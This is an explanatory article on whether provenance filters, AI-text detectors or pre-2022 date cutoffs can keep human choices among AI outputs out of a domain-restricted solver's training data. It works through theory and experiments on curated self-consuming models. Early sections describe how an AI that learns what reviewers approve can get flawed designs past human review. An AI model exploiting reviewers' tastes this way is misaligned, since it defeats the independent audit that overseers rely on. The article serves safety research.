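# Filtering training data by provenance or date to keep human choices among AI outputs away from domain-restricted AI

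## What the filters are meant to stop

A provenance filter keeps or removes an item of AI training data according to evidence of who or what made it. A date cutoff is cruder and keeps only items from before a given date, here usually the start of 2022, when AI-generated text was still rare. Researchers proposed both mainly because new AI models can get worse when they train on the output of older ones. Both might also be useful for AI safety. Some proposals call for an AI that is very good at mathematics or code but knows little about people. Such a system could still learn about people from the choices they make among AI outputs, once those choices reach public datasets.

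### Why a designer might want an ignorant solver

A domain-restricted solver is an AI trained only on one technical field. Its designers want it to have as little of a human model as possible. A human model is anything a system has learned that lets it predict how people think, judge or choose.

STEM AI, a proposal from 2020, is a simple version of the idea. The designer trains a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and uses transparency tools (methods for inspecting a network's internal workings) to check that the model is not reasoning about anything else. Such a model might still solve problems like protein folding well enough to transform medicine, and it would be much less able to trick people than a system with a detailed picture of their behaviour. One known weakness is that a model limited to its own field could still create other models that are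 not. Another is that a model without information about people is of little use for research on aligning other AIs with them.

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a more detailed reason for keeping an AI ignorant of people. It imagines engineers who want an advanced AI to design the mass transit system of a new city. They are not sure that the AI is safe, so they first test it on invented cities. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and metrics. How much this should reassure the engineers depends on what the AI knows. If it knows about transit and nothing about its reviewers, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also knows what reviewers approve of, the design may look good because the AI used that knowledge, and the reviewers have no independent way to tell.

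Suppose that half of the AI's designs are good, and that reviewers approve 90% of the good designs and 10% of the bad ones. Then 90% of the approved designs are good. If the AI learns what reviewers look for, so that they approve 60% of its bad designs, only 60% of the approved designs will be good, even though the reviewers are working as carefully as before. The engineers have lost what Kumar and Garrabrant call an independent audit. In their terms, a human model raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the human judgement that is supposed to check them.

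Keeping a system ignorant of its reviewers does not fully remove the problem. When reviewers reject a strange design, engineers change the system, and over many versions this favours systems whose flaws the reviewers happen to miss. Kumar and Garrabrant think this is weaker than a pressure inside the system because it operates less often. They compare the problem to a student who studies past tests instead of the material, and whose mark increasingly reflects skill at tests rather than knowledge. Critics answer that close human oversight may require a system that understands people to some degree, but the audit argument alone is enough to explain why a designer would want to know how information about reviewers gets into the system.

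### One proof, from choice to training data

A proof assistant is a program that mechanically checks whether a proof in a formal language is valid. Suppose a domain-restricted solver works inside one and offers a mathematician four proofs of the same lemma, all of which the checker accepts. The first takes three lines and calls an automatic search routine. The second spells out every step over forty lines. The third proves the lemma indirectly, through a much more general theorem. The fourth is short, uses sensible names for its intermediate results and reads like a textbook. The mathematician keeps the fourth, renames a variable, deletes the others and submits the proof to a public library, whose maintainers accept it. Some months later, the developers download the library and train the next version of the solver on it.

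The published proof is an adopted output, meaning an AI output that a person chose to keep, use or publish, with or without editing. The solver's next version can learn from it that a certain chain of steps proves a certain lemma. This is harmless mathematical knowledge of the kind the solver is meant to have. The mathematician's choice added nothing to that knowledge, because the checker had already passed all four proofs. Any information the choice carries (at most two bits, for one pick out of four) concerns taste in how long a proof should be, how general it should be, and how much opaque automation a reader will tolerate. This is the selection signal, the information about people carried by which AI outputs they adopted and which they dropped. If the checker had rejected two of the four proofs, part of the choice would have reflected validity, leaving less room for taste.

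In formal mathematics, an AI that has learned to prefer readable proofs cannot get an invalid proof past the checker. But people must still judge by reading whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant, whether a definition is the right one, and whether a lemma is worth having. Those judgements are less reliable when the AI knows what readers find convincing. The same knowledge does more damage in code review or engineering design, where no program can certify the whole result and reading is a much larger part of the audit.

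Adopted outputs deserve separate treatment from proofs that people write themselves. Both show people's taste, but adopted outputs also show which of the solver's own outputs get past its reviewers. In the exam comparison, a library of adopted outputs is close to a stack of past tests. It also puts the verdicts of the slow outer loop into the training data, where the next model can fit them directly.

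The signal is hard to block because it arrives late and without a label. Ordinary human feedback is easier to exclude. AI companies ask users to rate an answer with a thumb up or down, or to say which of two answers they prefer, and *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, by Burden, Chiodo and colleagues, describes how these ratings feed a separate stage of training. A developer who wants an ignorant solver can leave that stage out. The mathematician's choice of proof for the library reaches the solver months later, through somebody else's website, in a file that does not mention the three rejected proofs and may not mention an AI at all. The new model can learn from that choice without a label because it learns to predict what the library contains. If the library holds a larger proportion of textbook-like proofs than the old version used to produce, the new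 version will produce more of them. One file has almost no effect, but thousands of files that favor the same kind of proof do.

The proof example is hypothetical, but the same sequence has happened with images. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, using the case of Midjourney, which generates pictures from written descriptions. Midjourney offers four pictures, the user asks for a larger version of one, and only the enlarged pictures enter a public dataset called JourneyDB. They also prove that when an idealised model is repeatedly retrained on such picks, its outputs score higher and higher on whatever standard the users apply, even though its training data includes neither the standard nor the rejected pictures.

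### The three filters

A developer could try to block this route with a detector, provenance records or a date cutoff. Each method requires knowing something different about a file.

A detector is a program that estimates from text or code alone whether an AI wrote any of it, so it is the only one of these tools that a developer can use on any download with no recorded history. It depends on AI writing having statistical patterns that remain after a person edits it.

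A provenance record is a statement about a file's origin that a person or tool makes when the file is created. It might be a log entry, a note attached to a change in a code repository, or a hidden pattern in the text. The developer needs the record to exist, to be accurate, and to stay with the file when people copy it. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, recommend logging the generation settings, filters and lineage of every synthetic item in a training set. A company can do that for data it generates itself, but it has no such log for a proof that a stranger pasted into a library. And since the mathematician in the example renamed a variable, even an accurate record would show mixed authorship, with some parts written by a human and others by an AI, and the developer would still need a rule for such files.

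A date cutoff requires only a date that the developer can trust. Burden and colleagues compare data from before 2022 to steel made before the first nuclear explosions, which makers of sensitive instruments value because it is free of fallout. They regard collections from then as almost certainly clean, but warn that date stamps are easy to change, so a file's stated date is weaker evidence than a copy archived at the time. The cutoff also excludes everything people have written since.

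These tools measure AI involvement or age rather than choice, and AI involvement is only a proxy for the selection signal. A perfect AI detector would flag every proof from a bot that posts everything it generates, even though nobody selected those proofs. It would also pass a handwritten paragraph in which the mathematician explains why the textbook-like proof was the best of the four, which makes the preference explicit.

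Real detectors also make two kinds of mistakes. They miss some AI-involved items (false negatives), which leaves selection signals in the data, and they wrongly flag some purely human items (false positives), so the developer loses usable material. Sensitivity is the share of AI-involved items that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of purely human items that it flags. The invented counts below describe a library of 10,000 files with an AI share (the fraction of AI-involved items) of 20%.

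| | Flagged and removed | Passed and kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-involved files | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Purely human files | 400 | 7,600 | 8,000 |
| All files | 2,200 | 7,800 | 10,000 |

The sensitivity here is 1,800 out of 2,000, or 90%, and the false-positive rate is 400 out of 8,000, or 5%. Filtering reduces the AI-involved share of the library from 20% to about 2.6%, but it also removes 400 human files. This tradeoff depends heavily on the initial share. If only 2% of the library were AI-involved, the same detector would remove 180 AI-involved files and 490 human ones, so nearly three quarters of the files removed would be human work.

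### Tools from another problem

The case for these filters comes mostly from research on model collapse, the decline of generative models that train on the output of earlier models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes how collapse begins with the loss of rare cases and can end in output with little variety and little resemblance to the original data. Burden and colleagues illustrate the first step with hats. If 1% of people wear red hats and the rest wear blue, a random sample of 20 people contains no red hat about 82% of the time. A model that learns from such a sample will produce only blue hats, and its output then enters the next sample. In one experiment, Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly retrained a small language model on text from its predecessor. When they kept none of the original data, perplexity,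 a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 20 to 28 points from a starting value of 34. When they included a random 10% of the original data in each round, the models got only slightly worse.

In 2011, a team mostly at Google was already worried that its translation system was learning from its own translations on the web (Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues, *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction*). Among the Tagalog and English page pairs the team had collected as training data, 50.6% of the content came from pages with machine-translation plug-ins. The team's remedy was a watermark, in effect a provenance record inside the text. A secret function turns the word sequences of each candidate translation into ones and zeros, and the system favours good candidates with a surplus of ones. Ordinary text has roughly equal numbers of each, so a document with a large surplus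 of ones is probably the system's own, and the developers can discard it. The team chose a threshold that should wrongly flag 5% of unmarked documents, then measured recall, also called sensitivity.

Shumailov and colleagues end their paper by suggesting that companies share information about the origin of content. They warn that without this, developers may come to depend on data from before the mass adoption of language models, or on data collected directly from people.

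How well a filter prevents model collapse is a poor guide to how well it keeps out selection signals, because the two goals require removing different text. A developer worried about collapse can accept a good deal of AI text as long as every training round includes enough human data. Xie and Hu suggest a synthetic share of up to 10% for safety-critical reasoning and 30% to 50% for instruction-following models, and they advise adding curated synthetic data to a constant base of human data. Curated data is output that somebody chose to keep, so the best kind of AI text for avoiding collapse is the worst kind for a domain-restricted solver.

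In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) retrained two small language models over successive generations on a mixture of human and machine text, without labels showing which was which. A detector scored every item, and items rated more likely to be human had a higher chance of being selected for training. This prevented model collapse. When the mixture was half human and half machine, it worked better than a hypothetical perfect detector that deleted all the machine text. The method therefore protected model quality while keeping some AI output. It was more likely to keep output that looked human, which may well include output that a person has picked and polished.

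*Technohybridism* (2026) distinguishes a closed technical loop from an open social one. The literature on model collapse deals with the closed loop, where the concern is the quality of a model's output. In the open loop, people and institutions select which machine-made material persists, and that material then becomes training data. The filters come from work on the closed loop, but the mathematician's choice is part of the open one.

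A search of arXiv for papers from 2025 onward found no published test of any of these filters against selection signals, though one search could have missed such a test. The closest work does not settle whether the filters would succeed. Drayson and colleagues used a real detector and measured perplexity, accuracy, diversity, readability and likeness to human text, but not what a model has learned about preferences. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, do study preferences, including how users' tastes shift as they see more AI output. They show that training only on users' picks lets whichever output starts with an advantage take over, while a large enough share of reference data leads to a single stable outcome. They consider how much reference data to use and which data to choose, but not whether a developer could separate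 it from users' picks by provenance or date.

A direct test would train one solver on a whole library and another on the filtered version, then compare how well each predicts which proofs mathematicians had chosen from sets of correct ones. It would also need a third solver, trained on the library with as many files deleted at random as the filter removed, because a smaller library could by itself make the predictions worse.

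## What a model can learn from outputs that people chose

Ferbach and colleagues developed the main theory of how a model learns from people's choices among its outputs. They had image generators in mind, but their mathematics applies to any model whose outputs people sort before the next version trains on them. It gives a rough idea of how fast a preference spreads and what would slow it down.

### The K-choice model

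Suppose that a model answers each request with K independent outputs. Write pₜ(x) for the probability that it produces output x, where t counts how many times developers have retrained it. A person looks at the K outputs and keeps one. The reward r(x) is a number for how much people like x. People are not perfectly consistent, so the theory has them pick each output with a probability proportional to exp(r(x)), which is e (about 2.718) raised to the power r(x):

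P(pick x) = exp(r(x)) / (sum of exp(r) over the K outputs)

This is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard description of noisy choice, extended from two options to K. The choice probabilities depend only on differences in reward. When there are two outputs and one's reward is one unit higher than the other's, people pick it 73% of the time. If the gap is three units, they pick it 95% of the time.

The next version trains only on the picks. Training a generative model means adjusting it until it gives the training data the highest possible probability, and the ideal result is a model that produces each output exactly as often as it occurs in the data. The new model therefore has the same distribution as the picks, which works out to

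pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · H(x)

H(x) = average of K · exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + sum of exp(r) over the K − 1 rivals)

The average is over rivals from the same model. Without the K, the fraction is the chance that x wins against a particular set of rivals. The factor K is there because x could have been any of the K outputs on the screen. An output that wins 1/K of its contests has H = 1 and stays as common as it was. Since the chance of winning cannot exceed 1, H cannot exceed K. For example, when people choose among four outputs, one round can make an output at most four times as common.

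### Two kinds of correct proof

Suppose a solver writes two kinds of correct proof. Textbook proofs spell out the argument, and automated proofs leave most of the steps to a search routine. The two kinds are equally common at first. Users see two proofs at a time (K = 2), and textbook proofs have a reward one unit higher.

In the first round, a user sees two textbook proofs 25% of the time and must keep one. Another 25% of the time, both proofs are automated. In the remaining 50%, there is one of each, and the user keeps the textbook proof with probability 0.731. Textbook proofs therefore make up 0.25 + 0.50 × 0.731 = 0.616 of the picks. The formula for H gives the same answer. A textbook proof is paired with another textbook proof half the time, which contributes a factor of 1, and with an automated proof half the time, which contributes 2 × 0.731 = 1.462. The average is 1.231, and 0.50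 × 1.231 = 0.616.

The second round starts from a model that writes textbook proofs 61.6% of the time. Both proofs in a pair are now textbook proofs with probability 0.616² = 0.379, and the pair is mixed with probability 2 × 0.616 × 0.384 = 0.473. The new share of textbook proofs is 0.379 + 0.473 × 0.731 = 0.725.

The table continues the calculation and compares it with the limit of very large K, where each round multiplies the odds of a textbook proof by e.

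| Rounds of picking and retraining | Textbook share, K = 2 | Textbook share, very large K |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

For K = 2, each round adds 0.46 × a × (1 − a) to the current share a. The factor 0.46 comes from a reward gap of 1, which is an invented value, and the speed of the whole process depends on that gap. With a weaker preference, such as a gap of 0.1, the factor falls to about 0.05, and the share of textbook proofs would need more than 40 rounds to reach 0.90. Developers do not retrain that often, so a weak preference would change the next few versions of a solver only slightly.

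### Rising reward, and a hidden form of preference training

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(r) never falls from one round to the next. It rises by at least

(K − 1)/K × (variance of exp(r)) / exp(r\*)

where r\* is the highest reward that the original model's outputs reach. In the proof example the average starts at 1.86 and the variance is 0.74. The guaranteed rise is 0.14, and the actual rise is 0.20.

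The variance matters because a choice between two equally good outputs changes nothing. A solver that writes proofs in many styles gives its users more to choose between, so their choices change the next version more. A program could therefore provide a partial defence, without any filter, by rewriting every proof in a standard format before anyone sees it. Users could then no longer choose proofs by their layout or variable names, though they could still prefer one argument to another.

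If the original model sometimes produced outputs with the highest reward and the rounds continue forever, all the probability ends up on those outputs. Their relative proportions stay as they were in the original model, because people have no reason to prefer one to another. Picking can make a style of proof more common, but in this idealised setting it cannot create a style that the solver never used.

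Ferbach and colleagues also compare this loop with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train a model on people's ratings in a separate stage. Developers fit a reward function to the ratings and train the model to score highly on it, while a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to where it started. Ideally, the trained model's probabilities are proportional to p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β). In the picking loop with very large K, each round multiplies p(x) by exp(r(x)) and rescales, so after t rounds the probabilities are proportional to p₀(x) · exp(t · r(x)). The two formulas agree when β = 1/t. Two rounds of picking, which bring the textbook share to 0.88, therefore give the same result as ideal preference training with β = 1/2.

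Developers who leave that stage out of a solver's training can therefore still get its effect if they retrain on a library of users' favourite outputs. The effect is weaker when K is small, but two rounds of choosing between pairs bring the share to 0.72, about the same as one round with very large K.

### How much a pick can tell

The bound on H also limits how far each round can move the model. A standard measure of the distance between two distributions is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, here the average of log₂(pₜ₊₁(x)/pₜ(x)) over the new model's outputs. The ratio is H(x), which is always below K, so the divergence is below log₂ K bits. The limit is 1 bit for a choice between two outputs and 2 bits for a choice among four.

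The actual shift is usually much smaller. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) discusses a tighter formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n, for a picker who always takes the best of n outputs. In bits, that is 0.28 for two outputs and 0.92 for four. The users in the proof example don't always pick the best output, and their first round shifts the solver by only 0.04 bits.

However, this amount adds up over a library. Each published proof provides an average of 0.04 bits of evidence that the library came from picks like these and not from the solver's unsorted output. A thousand proofs provide about 39 bits, or odds of several hundred billion to one.

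Most methods of preference training require a record of which output lost. The picking loop requires neither that record nor a label, because leaving the rejected proofs out of the library changes the mix of proofs the new model learns from. Automated proofs made up half of what users saw and 38% of what they kept, so the new model will write them 38% of the time. Someone with access to both the old and new models could recover the reward, since for large K the logarithm of pₜ₊₁(x)/pₜ(x) equals r(x) minus a constant.

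It is less clear that the new solver has learned something about people. It may have only a tendency to write textbook proofs, with no representation of a reader. The library alone doesn't show whether textbook proofs are common because users picked them or because mathematicians write that way. But the tendency alone weakens the audit that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to protect, because the solver's outputs now depend on what its reviewers approve of.

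### Correctness and taste

One might hope that in mathematics people mostly choose proofs for being correct, so that their picks carry little else. To examine this, split the reward into two parts:

r(x) = c(x) + s(x)

Here c(x) stands for correctness and s(x) for taste. We set c(x) to 0 for a correct proof and to a very large negative number for an incorrect one, so nobody keeps an incorrect proof when a correct one is available.

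If a proof checker screens the outputs so that the user sees only correct proofs, every proof shown has c = 0. The probability that the user picks proof x is then exp(s(x)) divided by the sum of exp(s) over the K proofs, so the choice still depends on taste but no longer on correctness.

The checker makes the taste signal stronger. Suppose that half of the solver's proofs are wrong, a quarter are correct textbook proofs and a quarter are correct automated ones, and that users again choose between two. Without a checker, half of all pairs contain one wrong proof and one correct one. The user keeps the correct proof whatever its style, so these choices carry no information about taste. Another quarter of the pairs contain two correct proofs, and style affects the choice only in these pairs. Among the correct proofs that users keep, the textbook share is 0.54. If the checker removes wrong proofs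 before the user looks, style can affect the choice in every pair, and the share is 0.62, as in the original example.

If a program instead publishes every proof that passes the checker, with no person choosing among them, the reward is just c, which is the same for all correct proofs. The solver becomes more accurate over the rounds, but the proportions of textbook and automated proofs among its correct outputs don't change.

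In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025) study a similar arrangement with two pickers. A model's owner first filters the outputs for training, and the public then picks among the outputs of the retrained model. According to their theorem, when the two want different things, the owner decides which outputs survive and the public's taste decides which of those become common. A proof checker fits the owner's role well because its verdict is absolute. The team also tried the arrangement on GPT-2, a small language model, with preferences about response length. The public wanted five or six words, and the average settled at around four. This is weak support for the theorem because the paper gives the owner's preferred range as one to three words in one place, which would exclude four, and three to four in another, which would include it.

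Technical information is easiest to separate from taste in formal mathematics. The two are harder to separate in programming, because tests cover only some of what a program should do, and a reviewer who prefers readable code may be choosing partly for correctness that the tests missed. Even in mathematics, a preference for general lemmas is partly a judgement about which results will be useful later. A developer who removes all adopted outputs would lose this technical information along with the taste.

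### What the experiments tested

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on two artificial datasets and one set of photographs. The first artificial dataset was a mixture of eight Gaussians, which forms eight round clusters of points. The reward was highest within a fixed distance of one cluster's centre and fell off outside it. They retrained a small diffusion model (a generator that turns noise into data step by step) for five rounds, each time generating 10,000 points and keeping 5,000 through pairwise choices. By the end, the model produced points only from the favoured cluster. The other artificial dataset, two moons, consists of two interlocking crescents. The reward came from a small classifier's estimate of how likely a point was to belong to one particular crescent, and the model again stopped producing points from the other.

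The experiment with photographs used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. In each round the model generated 50,000 images and the selection procedure kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's estimated probability that an image showed an airplane, airplanes came to dominate the generated images within ten rounds.

A variation on this experiment is more relevant to taste. The team set the reward to the classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever the answer was. This rule does not favour any class directly, but the classifier is more confident about some classes than others, and the proportions of the ten classes drifted apart over the rounds. So a preference can spread traits that nobody was choosing. If mathematicians like short proofs, and short proofs in some library tend to use algebra, a solver retrained on their picks would also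 shift toward algebraic methods.

Formulas and classifiers, not people, made all of these choices, and they applied the same standard every time. The reward also depended on something simple, like position or the object in a picture, which a model can easily learn to reproduce, while a mathematician's view of whether a proof is elegant may depend on the lemma, the rest of the library and what the mathematician read last week. The experiments also measured what the models produced. They did not test whether a model could predict a choice between two new outputs, which is closer to what a human model means here.

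Some later evidence on text comes from *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026), in which Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues retrained the language model Qwen-2.5-1.5B for 30 rounds. In each round the model wrote 500 responses, a scoring program picked among them, and the team fine-tuned the model on the picks alone. Picking for helpfulness made the model more helpful and less safe, and picking for safety did the reverse. So the mechanism works on ordinary text with a real language model, even without labels or rejected outputs in the training data. But the scoring programs stood in for people, and this group of papers includes no similar experiment on proofs.

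### Users who disagree, change their minds or use other models

The original theory has a single reward function, but contributors to a real library have different tastes. Falahati and colleagues show that these tastes often do not cancel out. In their version, each pick follows one taste with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. If the two groups like clearly different outputs and K is large, the model settles into a mixture in which the first group's favourites have a share of about q. Suppose that 70% of picks come from people who like textbook proofs and 30% from people who like automated ones. If each group gives the other's favourites at most a tenth of the weight it gives its own, the share of textbook proofs must end up between 67% and 78%.

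This is worse than a single shared taste for someone trying to keep information about people out of a solver, because the solver's output now reflects how many of its users have each taste. But it only happens when the tastes are far enough apart. In an experiment with points on a plane, two favoured locations less than about 2 units apart led to a compromise between them instead of a lasting mixture.

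Users' preferences can also change. Wei and colleagues add a second equation to the loop, in which these preferences drift toward the average output of the current model. In their CIFAR-10 runs without real photographs, a model whose users initially preferred airplanes produced more than 95% airplanes after 20 rounds. When users initially preferred cats, the model came to produce mostly cats. If mathematicians behave in the same way, earlier versions of the solver partly shaped the preferences that a library reveals. The information would still not be harmless, because it would describe the current reviewers, whose approval matters for the audit.

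Public data also mixes the outputs of many models. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, trained two image generators on each other's outputs as well as their own. One had simulated users who liked warm colours, and the other had simulated users who liked cool ones. Each model's training data was half real photographs and half images picked by these users. The team then added picked images to the warm model's data, raising their share from 50% to 60%. This improved the model's score with its own users when no more than 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model. In a setting where more of it did, the added images lowered the score because many of them reflected the other group's taste.

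A solver trained on a library full of proofs from other companies' tools could similarly end up less attuned to its own users. It would still learn about the tastes of the mathematicians who use those tools, which may well be similar to those of its own users.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two small language models, one that summarised long articles and one that paraphrased short passages. When each trained only on data from the other, it improved on the kind of text it had trained on, but its score on its own task barely changed. Preferences learned from one kind of input may therefore carry over poorly to another. If so, a model trained on picks among short algebra proofs would learn little about what reviewers want from a long proof in topology.

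### When reference data changes the outcome

In all the loops that end with one output taking over, the model trains only on picks. Real training sets also contain reference data, which comes from a fixed source that the picking does not affect. For a solver, this could be a collection of proofs that people wrote themselves.

In the proof example, suppose textbook proofs make up half of the reference collection, and developers mix reference data into every round at a fixed proportion. With K = 2 and a reward gap of one unit, the textbook share settles at 0.89 if 10% of the data is reference data, 0.61 if 50% is, and 0.51 if 90% is, instead of climbing to 1. Even a small amount of reference data keeps textbook proofs from taking over completely, but it takes a large amount to bring the solver back near the original balance, and only 100% removes the preference entirely.

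Ferbach and colleagues prove two general results. If people like some outputs more than others, the average of exp(r), where r is the reward, stays above its level in the reference data. But if picks make up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of outputs people choose from each time, the model can move only a limited distance from the reference data, however many rounds of training follow. For K = 4 and a 10% share of picks, the limit is 0.58 bits. In their CIFAR-10 experiment with picks as one third of the data, the ten classes stayed roughly balanced while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

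*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) finds the same threshold while allowing for users who differ from each other and are inconsistent from day to day. Without reference data, a tiny change in the rewards can completely change the final outcome. For example, two equally popular kinds of proof would keep their shares forever, but the slightest advantage for one would eventually eliminate the other. When the reference share is above (K − 1)/K, there is only one possible outcome, and small changes in taste have only small effects on it. Reference data must therefore make up more than half of the data when users choose between two outputs, and more than three quarters when they choose among four.

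The guarantees become much weaker once preferences drift. When Wei and colleagues used 90% real photographs in each round, the classes stayed close to equal whether users had started out preferring airplanes or cats. But at the sharpness of choice used in those runs (5), their formula guarantees a single stable outcome only if users' picks make up less than about one part in ten billion of the data. With much less decisive users (a sharpness of 1), the limit is still only about 0.3%. They describe their constants as worst-case, and their theorem does not explain the stability they observed when picks made up 10% of the data.

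Reference data is also a poor defence against people who choose outputs strategically. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) mixed a limited number of real photographs with images chosen to push a model away from its users' preferences, but this did not stop the attack.

In each of these papers, whoever runs the training knows which items are AI outputs that people chose and which are reference data. Developers who download a public library to train a solver don't know this. Any chosen output that their filter misses ends up in the reference data and shifts the supposedly fixed balance toward what users like.

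## Controlled tests of detectors on text and code

Researchers can measure a detector's sensitivity and false-positive rate only when they know whether a person or a model wrote each item. Most therefore start with human text from before AI writing tools existed, have a model rewrite or replace it, and check how often a detector correctly distinguishes the versions.

### Two ways to recognise AI writing

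A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text a probability. AI text tends to consist of tokens with high probabilities, while people more often use an unlikely word. Likelihood detectors measure this difference with an ordinary language model and need no training on labelled examples. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the main versions. The simplest ones average the log probabilities of the tokens. DetectGPT makes small changes to a text and measures how far its probability falls, because the fall is usually larger for AI text.

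Binoculars, a detector from 2024, uses two models. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability, so a token with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. Average surprisal can mislead, since a text on an unusual subject contains improbable words whoever wrote it. Binoculars corrects for the subject by dividing:

score = (average surprisal of the actual tokens) / (average surprisal of the tokens that a second model predicts at the same places)

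Suppose the actual tokens in a text average 2.4 bits and the predicted ones average 3.0 bits. The score is 2.4/3.0, or 0.8, and a low score suggests AI. A person's text on the same subject might average 3.3 bits against the same 3.0, for a score of 1.1.

The other main kind of detector is a classifier trained on labelled examples. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) describes how developers usually build one. They collect human text from before 2022, ask a language model to rewrite each piece, and train a network to tell the originals from the rewrites. Pangram, a commercial detector, was trained on millions of texts from dozens of fields. Such classifiers can be more than 99% accurate on texts that resemble their training examples, sometimes even on single sentences.

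The overlap between human and AI writing limits how accurate any detector can be. Ren and colleagues state the limit in terms of total variation distance (TV), which is 0 if the two sources produce each text with the same probability and 1 if they never produce the same text. The average of a detector's accuracy on human items and its accuracy on AI items cannot exceed (1 + TV)/2, so its sensitivity cannot exceed its false-positive rate plus TV. If TV is 0.3, a detector that flags 1% of human items can catch at most 31% of AI items. The limit matters for proofs and short programs because there may be only a few natural ways to write them.

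All these methods produce a score, and the user chooses the threshold for flagging an item as AI-generated. With a stricter threshold, the detector wrongly flags fewer human items but misses more AI ones. Many researchers set the threshold so that the detector flags 1% of human items, and then report its sensitivity, which is the share of AI items it flags.

### Rewritten abstracts and fresh ones

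Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested Pangram and GPTZero, another commercial detector, on 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. The language model Gemini 3 Flash made three new versions of each abstract. For the lightest rewrite, its input was the abstract alone, with instructions to improve the prose and make it sound more human. A second rewrite also used the full article. For the third version, the model wrote a new abstract from the article with the original abstract removed. The table gives the share of AI versions that each detector missed.

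| Published | AI's task | Missed by Pangram | Missed by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2015 | Light rewrite of the abstract | 35.6% | 62.4% |
| 2013–2015 | Rewrite with the article at hand | 19.9% | 54.6% |
| 2013–2015 | Fresh draft from the article | 2.6% | 15.7% |
| 2023–2025 | Light rewrite of the abstract | 19.9% | 51.5% |
| 2023–2025 | Rewrite with the article at hand | 17.9% | 48.8% |
| 2023–2025 | Fresh draft from the article | 2.7% | 14.9% |

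The same model wrote all the versions, so the large differences come from the task it was given. Among the older abstracts, Pangram missed about 14 times as many light rewrites as fresh drafts. The older abstracts are the cleaner test because people may already have used AI to write some of the recent ones.

Neither detector flagged any of the 306 unmodified originals from 2013 to 2015. With a sample of that size, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1%. Pangram flagged 14.9% of the recent originals and GPTZero 8.9%, but nobody knows how many of those authors had help from an AI, so these figures are not false-positive rates.

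Pangram's miss rate for light rewrites is partly due to its threshold, which is set high to avoid flagging human text. Among the older abstracts, it gave a randomly chosen light rewrite a higher score than a randomly chosen original about 98% of the time. Wrongly flagging a human file does less harm when filtering training data than when accusing someone of cheating, so a solver's developer might accept losing 5% of the human files and could use a lower threshold to catch more rewrites.

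Both detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, tended to give lower scores to texts with more numbers and symbols, although the correlations were weak (between −0.15 and −0.20). Among the recent abstracts, Pangram caught 92% of the light rewrites in theology, 74% in chemistry and 70% in computer science, while GPTZero caught 58%, 46% and 36%. This suggests that detectors may miss more AI output in a solver's training data, which consists largely of symbols.

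In a smaller test, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, gave both detectors 200 human texts and 200 AI texts, including research abstracts, Wikipedia pages, Reddit posts and news articles, and neither made a mistake. This fits the low miss rates for fresh drafts, since each text was written entirely by a human or entirely by AI. They then tried 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had reported as AI-written. Both detectors classified about 30% of them as human. The true authors are unknown, so some of these may be human articles rather than misses.

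Software made to disguise AI text defeats both detectors almost completely, but mathematicians who submit proofs to a library usually have no reason to use such software.

Free likelihood detectors do much worse on scientific text. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 language model versions rewrite 4,000 abstracts published between 2009 and 2018. Each model reduced an abstract to a list of key points, then wrote a new abstract from the list. At a 1% false-positive rate, Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT (a faster variant of DetectGPT) and two older free classifiers each missed more than two thirds of every model's rewrites.

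### AI code inside human files

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, ran the most relevant test for a code solver, because they counted a file as AI-involved if an AI wrote any part of it. The test set had 2,541 human files from public repositories and 11,773 AI-involved ones. In the basic version, one model described a human file and another wrote a new file from the description without access to the original. In other versions, the AI was given the original, completed a file a person had started, edited scattered lines, or filled in gaps.

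Their detector combines the two approaches. They made two copies of a small code model and trained one on AI files and the other on human files. Each token's score is the difference between its log probabilities under the two copies:

s = log p(token, AI copy) − log p(token, human copy)

The subtraction removes the part of the probability that depends only on how predictable the code is. The simplest version of the detector averages s over the whole file. Another version scores blocks of 16 lines, using the surrounding code as context, then averages the block scores. The table shows the share of AI-involved files that each version caught at a 1% false-positive rate, with Binoculars for comparison.

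| What the AI did | Block version | Token average | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the whole file from a description | 75.5% | 79.4% | 0.1% |
| The same, with models absent from the training data | 84.2% | 80.1% | 0.1% |
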